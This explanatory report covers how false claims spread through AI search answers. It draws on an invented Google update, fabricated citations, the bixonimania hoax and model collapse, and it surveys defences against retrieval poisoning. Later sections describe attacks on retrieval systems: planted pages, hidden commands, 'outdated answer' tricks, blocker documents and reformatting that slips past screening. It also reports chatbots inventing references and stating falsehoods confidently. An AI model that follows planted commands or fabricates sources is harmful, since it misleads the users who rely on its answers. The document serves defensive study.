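False text can reach a search engine without anyone planting it. Suppose the shop's assistant guesses that the ladder holds 120 kg, and the shop's website automatically publishes the assistant's answers. A comparison site copies the figure, and three blogs that use AI to write buying guides copy it from there. When another customer later asks a chatbot about the ladder, the chatbot finds five pages that give 120 kg and links to all of them, so the answer looks well sourced even though all five pages repeat the same guess.

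### The "Perspectives" update

Google's core updates are broad changes to how it ranks pages. They can greatly reduce a website's traffic, so people who work in search follow them closely. *The AI Slop Loop*, by the search consultant Lily Ray, describes how she asked Perplexity in 2025 for the latest news in her field. The answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that rewarded "deeper expertise".

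No such update had taken place. Ray knew that Google had not named its core updates for years, and that it already used the name "Perspectives" for a feature of its search results. Perplexity cited two pages from the blogs of search marketing agencies, and Ray judged that AI had written both.

Other sites carried the story too. LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update* (2025), an agency's guide dated 15 October, presents "Perspective" as real and describes a tiebreaker that favours first-hand experience. Ray does not name the two blogs that Perplexity cited, so this guide may not be one of them. When she wrote her account in 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode were still describing the update as fact. If she questioned a model further, it would apparently answer that the update didn't exist.

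Ray's "working theory" of the update's origin is that a model invented a detail in one article, and that automated sites copied it until several pages described the update. Nobody has identified the first page or shown that a model, rather than a person, made it up. The path from the agency blogs to Perplexity's answer is much better documented.

An invented event easily creates a data void, because people seldom write articles about a month in which nothing happened.

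In January 2026 Ray tested how easily this could happen again. She published an AI-generated article on her blog about another core update that never took place, and added that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim and connected the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

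This page was planted, but feeds and automated copying soon carried the story to other sites without Ray's help. She deleted the article, but that did not remove the copies.

A retelling of Ray's explanation on the website of Something Inc. contains a new error. It claims that she invented the "Perspectives" update and spread it through a handful of blog posts, which confuses the case she discovered with the test she ran later. It is unclear whether a person or a model made this mistake, but a system that searches for the origin of the update can now find this false account.

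### Why five copies count as one

Ray argues that AI search tools treat repetition as consensus. Her examples don't measure how much repetition adds, and in her January test a single page was enough. But if a system or reader treats the number of pages as evidence, copies can make a weak claim look almost certain.

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before anyone searches, that the ladder's limit is 120 kg. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that a page is three times as likely to give 120 kg if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Each independent page multiplies the odds by 3, so five of them give

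(1/9) × 3⁵ = 27

or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose four of the pages copied the first without checking. They would give 120 kg whether the figure was right or wrong, so each of them multiplies the odds by 1. Only the first page counts, and the odds are

(1/9) × 3 = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%.

A copy is some evidence that a figure is true if the copier might have noticed an error. If each copier has a 20% chance of reading the ladder's label and would then drop a wrong figure, copiers always repeat a true figure and repeat a false one 80% of the time. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds that the figure is true by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

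| How the other four pages got the figure | Probability that 120 kg is right |
|---|---|
| Each found it independently | 96% |
| Each copied it, with a 20% chance of checking | 45% |
| Each copied it without checking | 25% |

Pages with different wording can also share one guess, if their authors all asked the same chatbot.

### How often models invent references

This loop is unusually easy to see in academic references, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental disorders and looked up all 176 references. They found no source for 35 (19.9%). Another 64 referred to real works but contained errors such as a wrong year or page number. In total, 99 references (56%) were invented or faulty, although the abstract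 puts the share at "nearly two-thirds".

The rate depended on the subject:

| Disorder | Invented references |
|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 29% |

Depression has by far the largest literature of the three disorders, so the pattern fits the finding that models guess more often about facts that rarely appear in their training data. But the pattern comes from only two reviews per disorder and one model that is now old.

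Testing only whether a reference's link opened was a poor check. GPT-4o gave a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a publication, for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs opened unrelated articles.

*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they fabricated between 14% and 95% of their citations. The rate was 28% for publications from 2000 and almost 99% for those from 2025, which a model answering from memory has had little or no chance to learn. When the models checked citations, their average accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so asking a model to confirm a reference from memory may do more harm than good.

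An invented reference often contains real details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that models attach the names of real researchers to titles that nobody has published. Such a reference has the right format and suits the subject, and an expert reviewer may recognise the names and read on without checking it.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors have published papers containing some of these references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three major conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 such references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. About two-thirds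 were completely fabricated, and the rest combined real details with false ones.

Computer science education research has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. One reference credited a paper to several prominent scholars who had not written it, and gave a starting page on which no paper in that volume begins. At the field's main conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

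To estimate the total, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large databases and then on Google Scholar. Some references had always failed such checks, for instance because of formatting faults, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before chatbots became common:

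estimated hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before

| Collection | Estimated share of references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed journal papers) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. Their method can't prove that any particular reference was invented. But subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the explanation that AI tools are inventing references.

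These shares are far below the rates at which models fabricate references in tests. Most authors evidently don't paste in a chatbot's reference list unchecked, or they use tools that search for sources. The remaining errors are spread across many papers, usually a few in an otherwise normal list, so readers can't avoid them by ignoring a small number of bad papers.

Later checks remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. The researchers also tracked 2,241 biology preprints to journal publication and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

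The researchers accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This is sensible for obscure books and reports that no database lists, but an invented title would also pass once enough authors had copied it from one another. The true total of invented references may therefore be higher.

### Bixonimania, a disease that nobody has

In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. She told Scientific American that she wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in a model's answers (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where papers appear without peer review.

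The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial of blue light and contains many clues that it is a joke. The lead author's name roughly means "lying loser", the participants are "made-up individuals", and the money came from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The reference list includes supposed papers on bixonimania dated 2023, before the team had announced the disease.

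Chatbots soon repeated the claim. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays reporting by *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids.

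These reports give examples but no error rate. In Osmanovic Thunström's own conversations about symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

She designed the experiment around training data from Common Crawl, but the April answers probably came from live web searches. The first blog post appeared only in March 2024, and developers rarely release a new model within weeks of collecting its training data. Later models may have learned the term in training.

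At least one article in a peer-reviewed journal treated the disease as real. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in *Cureus*, reports on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the fake trial. We don't know how the researchers found the trial, so the case doesn't prove that a chatbot misled them. The clues in the preprint suggest that nobody involved had read it carefully.

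Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more inclined to accept the disease. That is plausible, but she does not describe comparing their answers before and after it. There were now two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article about bixonimania, all based on one team's invention.

*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, almost two years after posting it and three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment.

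### Model collapse

Model-written text can also do harm when it contains no false claims. If developers train each new model on the previous one's output, rare material gradually disappears, which researchers call model collapse. In the "Perspectives" case, by contrast, one false claim became more common, and this required no training.

Chance alone can cause the loss. Suppose 1,000 sentences about ladders include one about a rare folding model. A language model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the folding ladder is

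(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the next model is trained only on the new sentences, it can't recover what they omit. After ten such rounds, there is about an 84% chance that the folding ladder, which started with one sentence, has disappeared. The chance is about 18% for a ladder that started with ten sentences, and one that started with hundreds is almost certain to survive. Real models may lose rare material faster if they generate text at a low temperature.

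Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They gave it passages of 64 tokens, had it continue each one, and used the continuations to train the next generation. After several generations, the text became repetitive and strange. In one example, the ninth model responded to a passage about old church buildings by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

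In that design, the researchers replaced the human text with model output in every round. When they kept a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pursued this point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacing the old data with adding each new batch to everything collected before. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced. If the first round has an error of E, the tenth has an error of 10E. With accumulation, the error after n rounds is at most

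E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64E, however many rounds follow. The human text stays in the collection, and each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. Experiments with small language models showed the same difference, with performance declining under replacement but not under accumulation.

Developers are closer to the second case, since old web pages and archives remain available. OpenAI lists text generated by its earlier models among the training data for GPT-6 Astra, alongside much other material. The 2024 collapse experiment therefore doesn't predict well what will happen to developers who keep their human data, although in the proof, accumulating data only limits the damage.

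Old archives don't contain human text about new things. For a ladder that went on sale last month, the manufacturer's sheet may be the only original source, and a developer has to collect it before AI-written descriptions outnumber it. Keeping every human-written page from before 2022 wouldn't correct the "Perspectives" story either, because none of those pages could mention an update supposedly released in 2025.

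## Making answers harder to manipulate

The shop can't stop anyone from claiming in a review that the ladder holds 200 kg. Google treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, but it may never notice a single ladder review. The shop does control which pages its assistant reads and how the assistant uses them. It can add safeguards at several points between the search and the reply, though most of them slow the reply or reduce the number of correct answers.

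### Choosing and ranking sources

The strictest safeguard is to limit the assistant to a list of trusted sources. For load limits, the assistant could be allowed to read only the shop's own checked records and the manufacturers' websites. The planted review would then never reach the model, however convincing it was.

A milder option is to keep all the pages but rank some kinds of source higher. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the formula

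score = similarity × reliability

Suppose the review has a similarity of 0.9 to the customer's question, and the manufacturer's product sheet has a similarity of 0.7. If the shop multiplies these by a credibility rating of 1 for manufacturers and 0.4 for anonymous reviews, the sheet scores 0.7 and the review 0.36. In a test on 120 health documents, this method raised the precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72, but those documents came with labels that identified the less credible sources. On the open web, the shop would have to work out who wrote each page, and scammers have already put false phone numbers on hacked university sites.

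Both methods can also exclude or underrate small sources that are right. If a repair workshop warned on its website that the rungs of this ladder tend to crack, a list of manufacturers would exclude the warning, and the formula would probably rate the workshop no higher than the anonymous reviewer. Reviews may be the only evidence on some questions, such as whether the ladder wobbles on grass.

The shop can limit this loss by letting unlisted pages make the assistant more cautious but never less cautious. The assistant would pass the question to staff if such a page reported cracked rungs, but it would ignore a claim of 200 kg. A competitor could abuse this rule by posting false warnings, but an unnecessary call to the shop does less harm than a fall.

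### Checking dates

Preferring recent pages helps with facts that change, such as prices or who is prime minister, but it can exclude the best source for a fact that hasn't changed. For example, the load limit of a ladder made in 2015 is still the one on its label, and the best page about that limit may be ten years old.

Attackers can also exploit the preference. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CorruptRAG, in which the planted text calls the correct answer outdated and offers a false one as the latest. Whoever writes a page also chooses the date it displays. The shop should therefore rely on dates it recorded itself, such as when its staff last compared a record with the label.

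### Merging copied pages

Five pages that copied one guess should count as one source. Software that deletes identical pages won't achieve this. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that such a filter had no effect on the PoisonedRAG attack, because a model had written each false text separately and no two were the same.

Software that compares meanings would catch more copies, but it would also merge honest pages written by people who found the same figure independently. "The A40 holds 150 kg" reads much the same whether the writer copied it or tested the ladder. The shop has to group pages by where their figure came from, using clues such as a shared publisher, a link to the same page or the same odd mistake. This takes staff time, and the source of the figure is unclear on many pages. For load limits, it is safest to count all pages of unknown origin as one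 source.

### Answering from each passage separately

Once the shop has merged the copies, it can require several sources to agree. A model that reads all the passages together doesn't count them, and one persuasive passage can decide the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that avoids this by showing the model one passage at a time. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieved text.) The system asks the same question with each passage, tells the model to say "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

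Here are three possible results for the ladder, each with ten passages. The planted passages all give 200 kg.

| Answer | Two planted | Six planted | Two planted in a data void |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kg | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 170 kg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 kg | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Winner of the vote | 150 kg | 200 kg | 200 kg |

With two planted passages, the system can guarantee the result. Among the eight honest passages, 150 kg leads its closest rival by 5 − 1 = 4 votes. Two planted passages can add at most two votes to any rival, so 150 kg still wins. In general, the result is guaranteed if the lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

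With six planted passages, the system gives the false figure even though every other passage is correct. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that even a person couldn't answer reliably from such passages alone.

In the data void, two of the ten passages are planted, as in the first case, but seven of the others don't mention the load limit and so aren't counted in the vote. That gives the attacker two of the three votes. Retrieving 50 passages instead of ten wouldn't help if the additional 40 don't give the limit either.

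Voting is simple when the answers are numbers in the same unit. For free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps the common ones and has the model write a final answer from them. In the tests on short answers, it kept a keyword that appeared in at least three answers or in at least 20% of the answers that weren't "I don't know". In the first case above, 20% of eight answers is 1.6, so two answers would be enough to keep "200 kg". The model would then receive both 150 kg and 200 kg without the counts, so for load limits the shop should count the votes directly.

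Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search per question, one of them planted. On multiple-choice questions, they could guarantee a correct answer to 69% or 71% of the questions, depending on the model, whatever the planted passage said. For questions with short free-text answers, the guarantee covered 26% to 38%. These figures are minimums, and RobustRAG did better against the two kinds of attack they tried, which succeeded at most 15% of the time. With five of the ten passages planted, they could not guarantee any correct answers.

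The method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Accuracy fell only slightly on most questions when nobody attacked, but the method did worse on longer texts. Biographies by one model scored 65 out of 100 with the keyword method and 78 without it. Isolation also makes it hard to combine facts, for example when one page gives the ladder's limit and another says the limit applies only with a wall bracket. The models tested are now old, so the percentages may not describe current ones, but the arithmetic of the vote applies to any model.

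### Newer methods

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately. It then looks for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and gives the model those passages in full. If two groups are equally large, it uses the one with the higher-ranked search results.

In a test on recent news with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, the researchers put a malicious instruction in the top result:

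| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% |

ReliabilityRAG also largely solved the problem with biographies, scoring 80 to RobustRAG's 61. But its mathematical guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the passages are planted.

Shen and colleagues trust search rankings because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rankings and dates because attackers can influence both. Rankings are probably a useful signal on popular subjects, where a planted page has to beat many good ones, but they are little help with an obscure ladder. In the data void above, a high rank would let the manufacturer's sheet prevail over one planted page but not over two that agree.

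PRA-RAG avoids the repeated model calls. It turns combinations of passages into lists of numbers and looks for the combination whose list is closest to the majority. Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one dataset with 20% of the passages planted. The method needs more than half of the combinations to contain no planted passages. If it compares pairs from ten passages, two planted passages leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, which is enough, but three leave only 21. It might also work less well in the ladder case, because two passages that differ only in a number can have very similar lists.

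### Attackers who know the defence

Most tests use attacks designed before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence first. Mohanty and colleagues built a three-layer defence that screened new documents, ranked the retrieved ones by trust, and had models from three companies vote on the answer. It cut the success rate of the standard attack from 79% to 1%. When they then changed only the formatting of the false documents, all 500 passed the screening and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a system with no defence.

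Using three models gave little protection because they all read the same passages. In one analysis, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale up to 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time. Asking several models therefore does not replace isolating the passages.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) gives a more general reason why screening fails, which is that the attacker controls the wording of a planted page.

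Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it more successful. In a test on building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that none of three adapted attacks outperformed the ordinary one. Text written to pass a check may have less influence on the model's answer. But the ordinary attack succeeded only about 16% of the time even without a defence, so the adapted attacks had little success to preserve.

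### Keeping commands out of the evidence

A system should treat retrieved pages as sources of facts and never as instructions. In the RobustRAG tests, a command hidden in one of ten passages controlled between 66% and 97% of the short answers from undefended systems. Voting reduced this to 15% or less. A system can also keep commands away from the model that writes the answer.

Mohanty and colleagues describe such a design, called Cordon-MAS. One model turns each document into a list of claims, another compares the claims, and the model that writes the answer receives only the claims that pass. This takes three or four model calls in a row. The shop could use a simpler version that extracts only a product number, a figure and a unit from each page. A command such as "Recommend this shop" doesn't fit in a field for kilograms. But a hidden command could still make the model that reads the page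 enter a false figure. The model will also copy a false figure, such as 200 kg, if the page itself states it.

A warning in the assistant's instructions is much weaker protection. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) told a model to be cautious about unreliable evidence and gave it one planted passage per question. The warning raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. A sensible-sounding instruction can therefore backfire, though the test doesn't show how well a warning against commands would work, because the planted passages contained false facts instead.

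### Checking each sentence against its source

After the model writes its answer, another program can compare each sentence with the passage it cites. This can catch citations to real sources that don't support the claim, which were a common fault of the legal and news assistants in the tests.

The program may be a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Shen and colleagues compared answers using one that was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. If a checker has a 91% chance of judging each sentence correctly, independently of the others, it will judge every sentence in a five-sentence answer correctly only 62% of the time. It will delete some true sentences and let some unsupported ones through. For load limits, the shop can add a simple program that compares the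 number, the unit and the product number.

A citation check can't detect a planted page, because the review does support the figure of 200 kg.

### Abstaining when support is thin

The assistant can decline to answer unless it has a checked record or two independent sources that agree. In the data void, the two planted reviews would count as one source if the shop can't tell where they got their figure. That source and the manufacturer's sheet would disagree, so the assistant would refer the customer to the label. Developers can also train models to abstain, but the shop can enforce this rule itself, however confident the model is.

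The rule also makes the assistant decline to answer when only one honest page has the right answer, which is common for obscure products. Attackers can exploit the rule too. Tan and colleagues mention an attack in which one "blocker" document makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. Someone who wanted to hurt the ladder's sales could use such a document, although no customer would get a false limit.

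Some systems abstain when the search results look suspicious. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores. With one planted passage among five, two of the detectors stopped 59 of 60 bad answers on one set of questions. When all five passages were planted, they stopped none of 96, probably because there were no normal scores left for the planted ones to differ from.

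How strict the defence should be depends on how many pages an attacker has planted, which the shop can't know in advance. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) notes that voting often fails when there are many planted pages, and that aggressive filtering can discard useful passages when there are few.

### The rules for the ladder

For load limits, the shop can avoid most of these problems by using the manufacturer's record, which is a better source than the web. The assistant first looks up the ladder by its exact product number. If the record passes its checks, the assistant answers from it and ignores the reviews, even if ten of them give the limit as 200 kg.

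If the record gives 330 kg, it fails the range check and loses its priority. The review shouldn't replace it, even though the review's limit of 200 kg would pass the check because it is within the shop's range of 50 to 250 kg. Instead, the assistant looks for the manufacturer's product sheet. If it doesn't find one, it tells the customer to read the label and alerts the staff.

The assistant can then use web search to answer questions when no record exists and a wrong answer would do little harm. It should say where such an answer comes from, for example "according to two customer reviews".

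### A test plan

The shop should test its safeguards on a private copy of its document store. A false page on the live web could mislead real customers, and other sites might copy it, as they copied Ray's invented Google update.

Staff first collect questions whose answers they have checked, including some that only one document answers. They then write false documents with plausible wrong figures and add them to the copy, one per question in some tests and several in others. Whoever writes these documents should know how the safeguards work and try to get past them. Dahal and Xiong recommend saving four answers to every question, with and without the planted documents and with the safeguards on and off. Everything else stays the same. These results for 100 questions are invented:

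| Documents | Safeguards | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Clean | On | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| Planted | Off | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Planted | On | 70 | 10 | 20 |

The safeguards prevent most of the damage from planted documents, but they lose ten right answers out of 100 when nobody attacks. Suppose planted pages affect 1% of real questions. In 10,000 questions, the safeguards would prevent about 340 wrong answers and lose about 965 right ones. They are worth using only if a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right one does good, which is true for questions about load limits but probably not for questions about colours.

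Totals can hide errors that a safeguard introduces. In one test by Dahal and Xiong, a filtering method called TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 bad answers and cause 20 new ones. The software had treated every answer containing the false claim as bad. When the researchers read the answers, they confirmed 16 of the improvements but only 6 of the new errors. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. The shop's staff should read every answer that changes, because this kind of software would count a good answer such as "One review says 200 kg, but the label says 150 kg" as an error.

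*GuardRAG* (2026) uses two further measures that help locate a fault: the share of retrieved planted documents that a filter removes and the share of good documents it removes by mistake. Staff can also take the planted documents out and repeat the question, as they would when tracing any other error.

### Whether people check

Many assistants warn that they can make mistakes, and some link to their sources, but these measures help only if people act on them. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a research review of AI advisers that organisations provide to groups such as patients, students and customers. In that review, warnings about hallucinations had weak and mixed effects, and evidence on source citations was limited.

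The review separates four things a user might do: doubt an answer, check it, check it successfully and then act differently. For example, a customer may know that chatbots make mistakes and still follow a chatbot's advice. Most of the studies measured how much people relied on AI, and fewer measured checking directly.

The shop's own records have the same gap. They can show that a customer clicked on a source, but not whether the customer read it or noticed that it described a different ladder. A customer who opens the planted review will find 200 kg there and may trust the answer more. To test whether a warning works, the shop could give volunteers a real ladder and an assistant that sometimes states the wrong limit. It could then count how many read the label before deciding whether the ladder would hold them.
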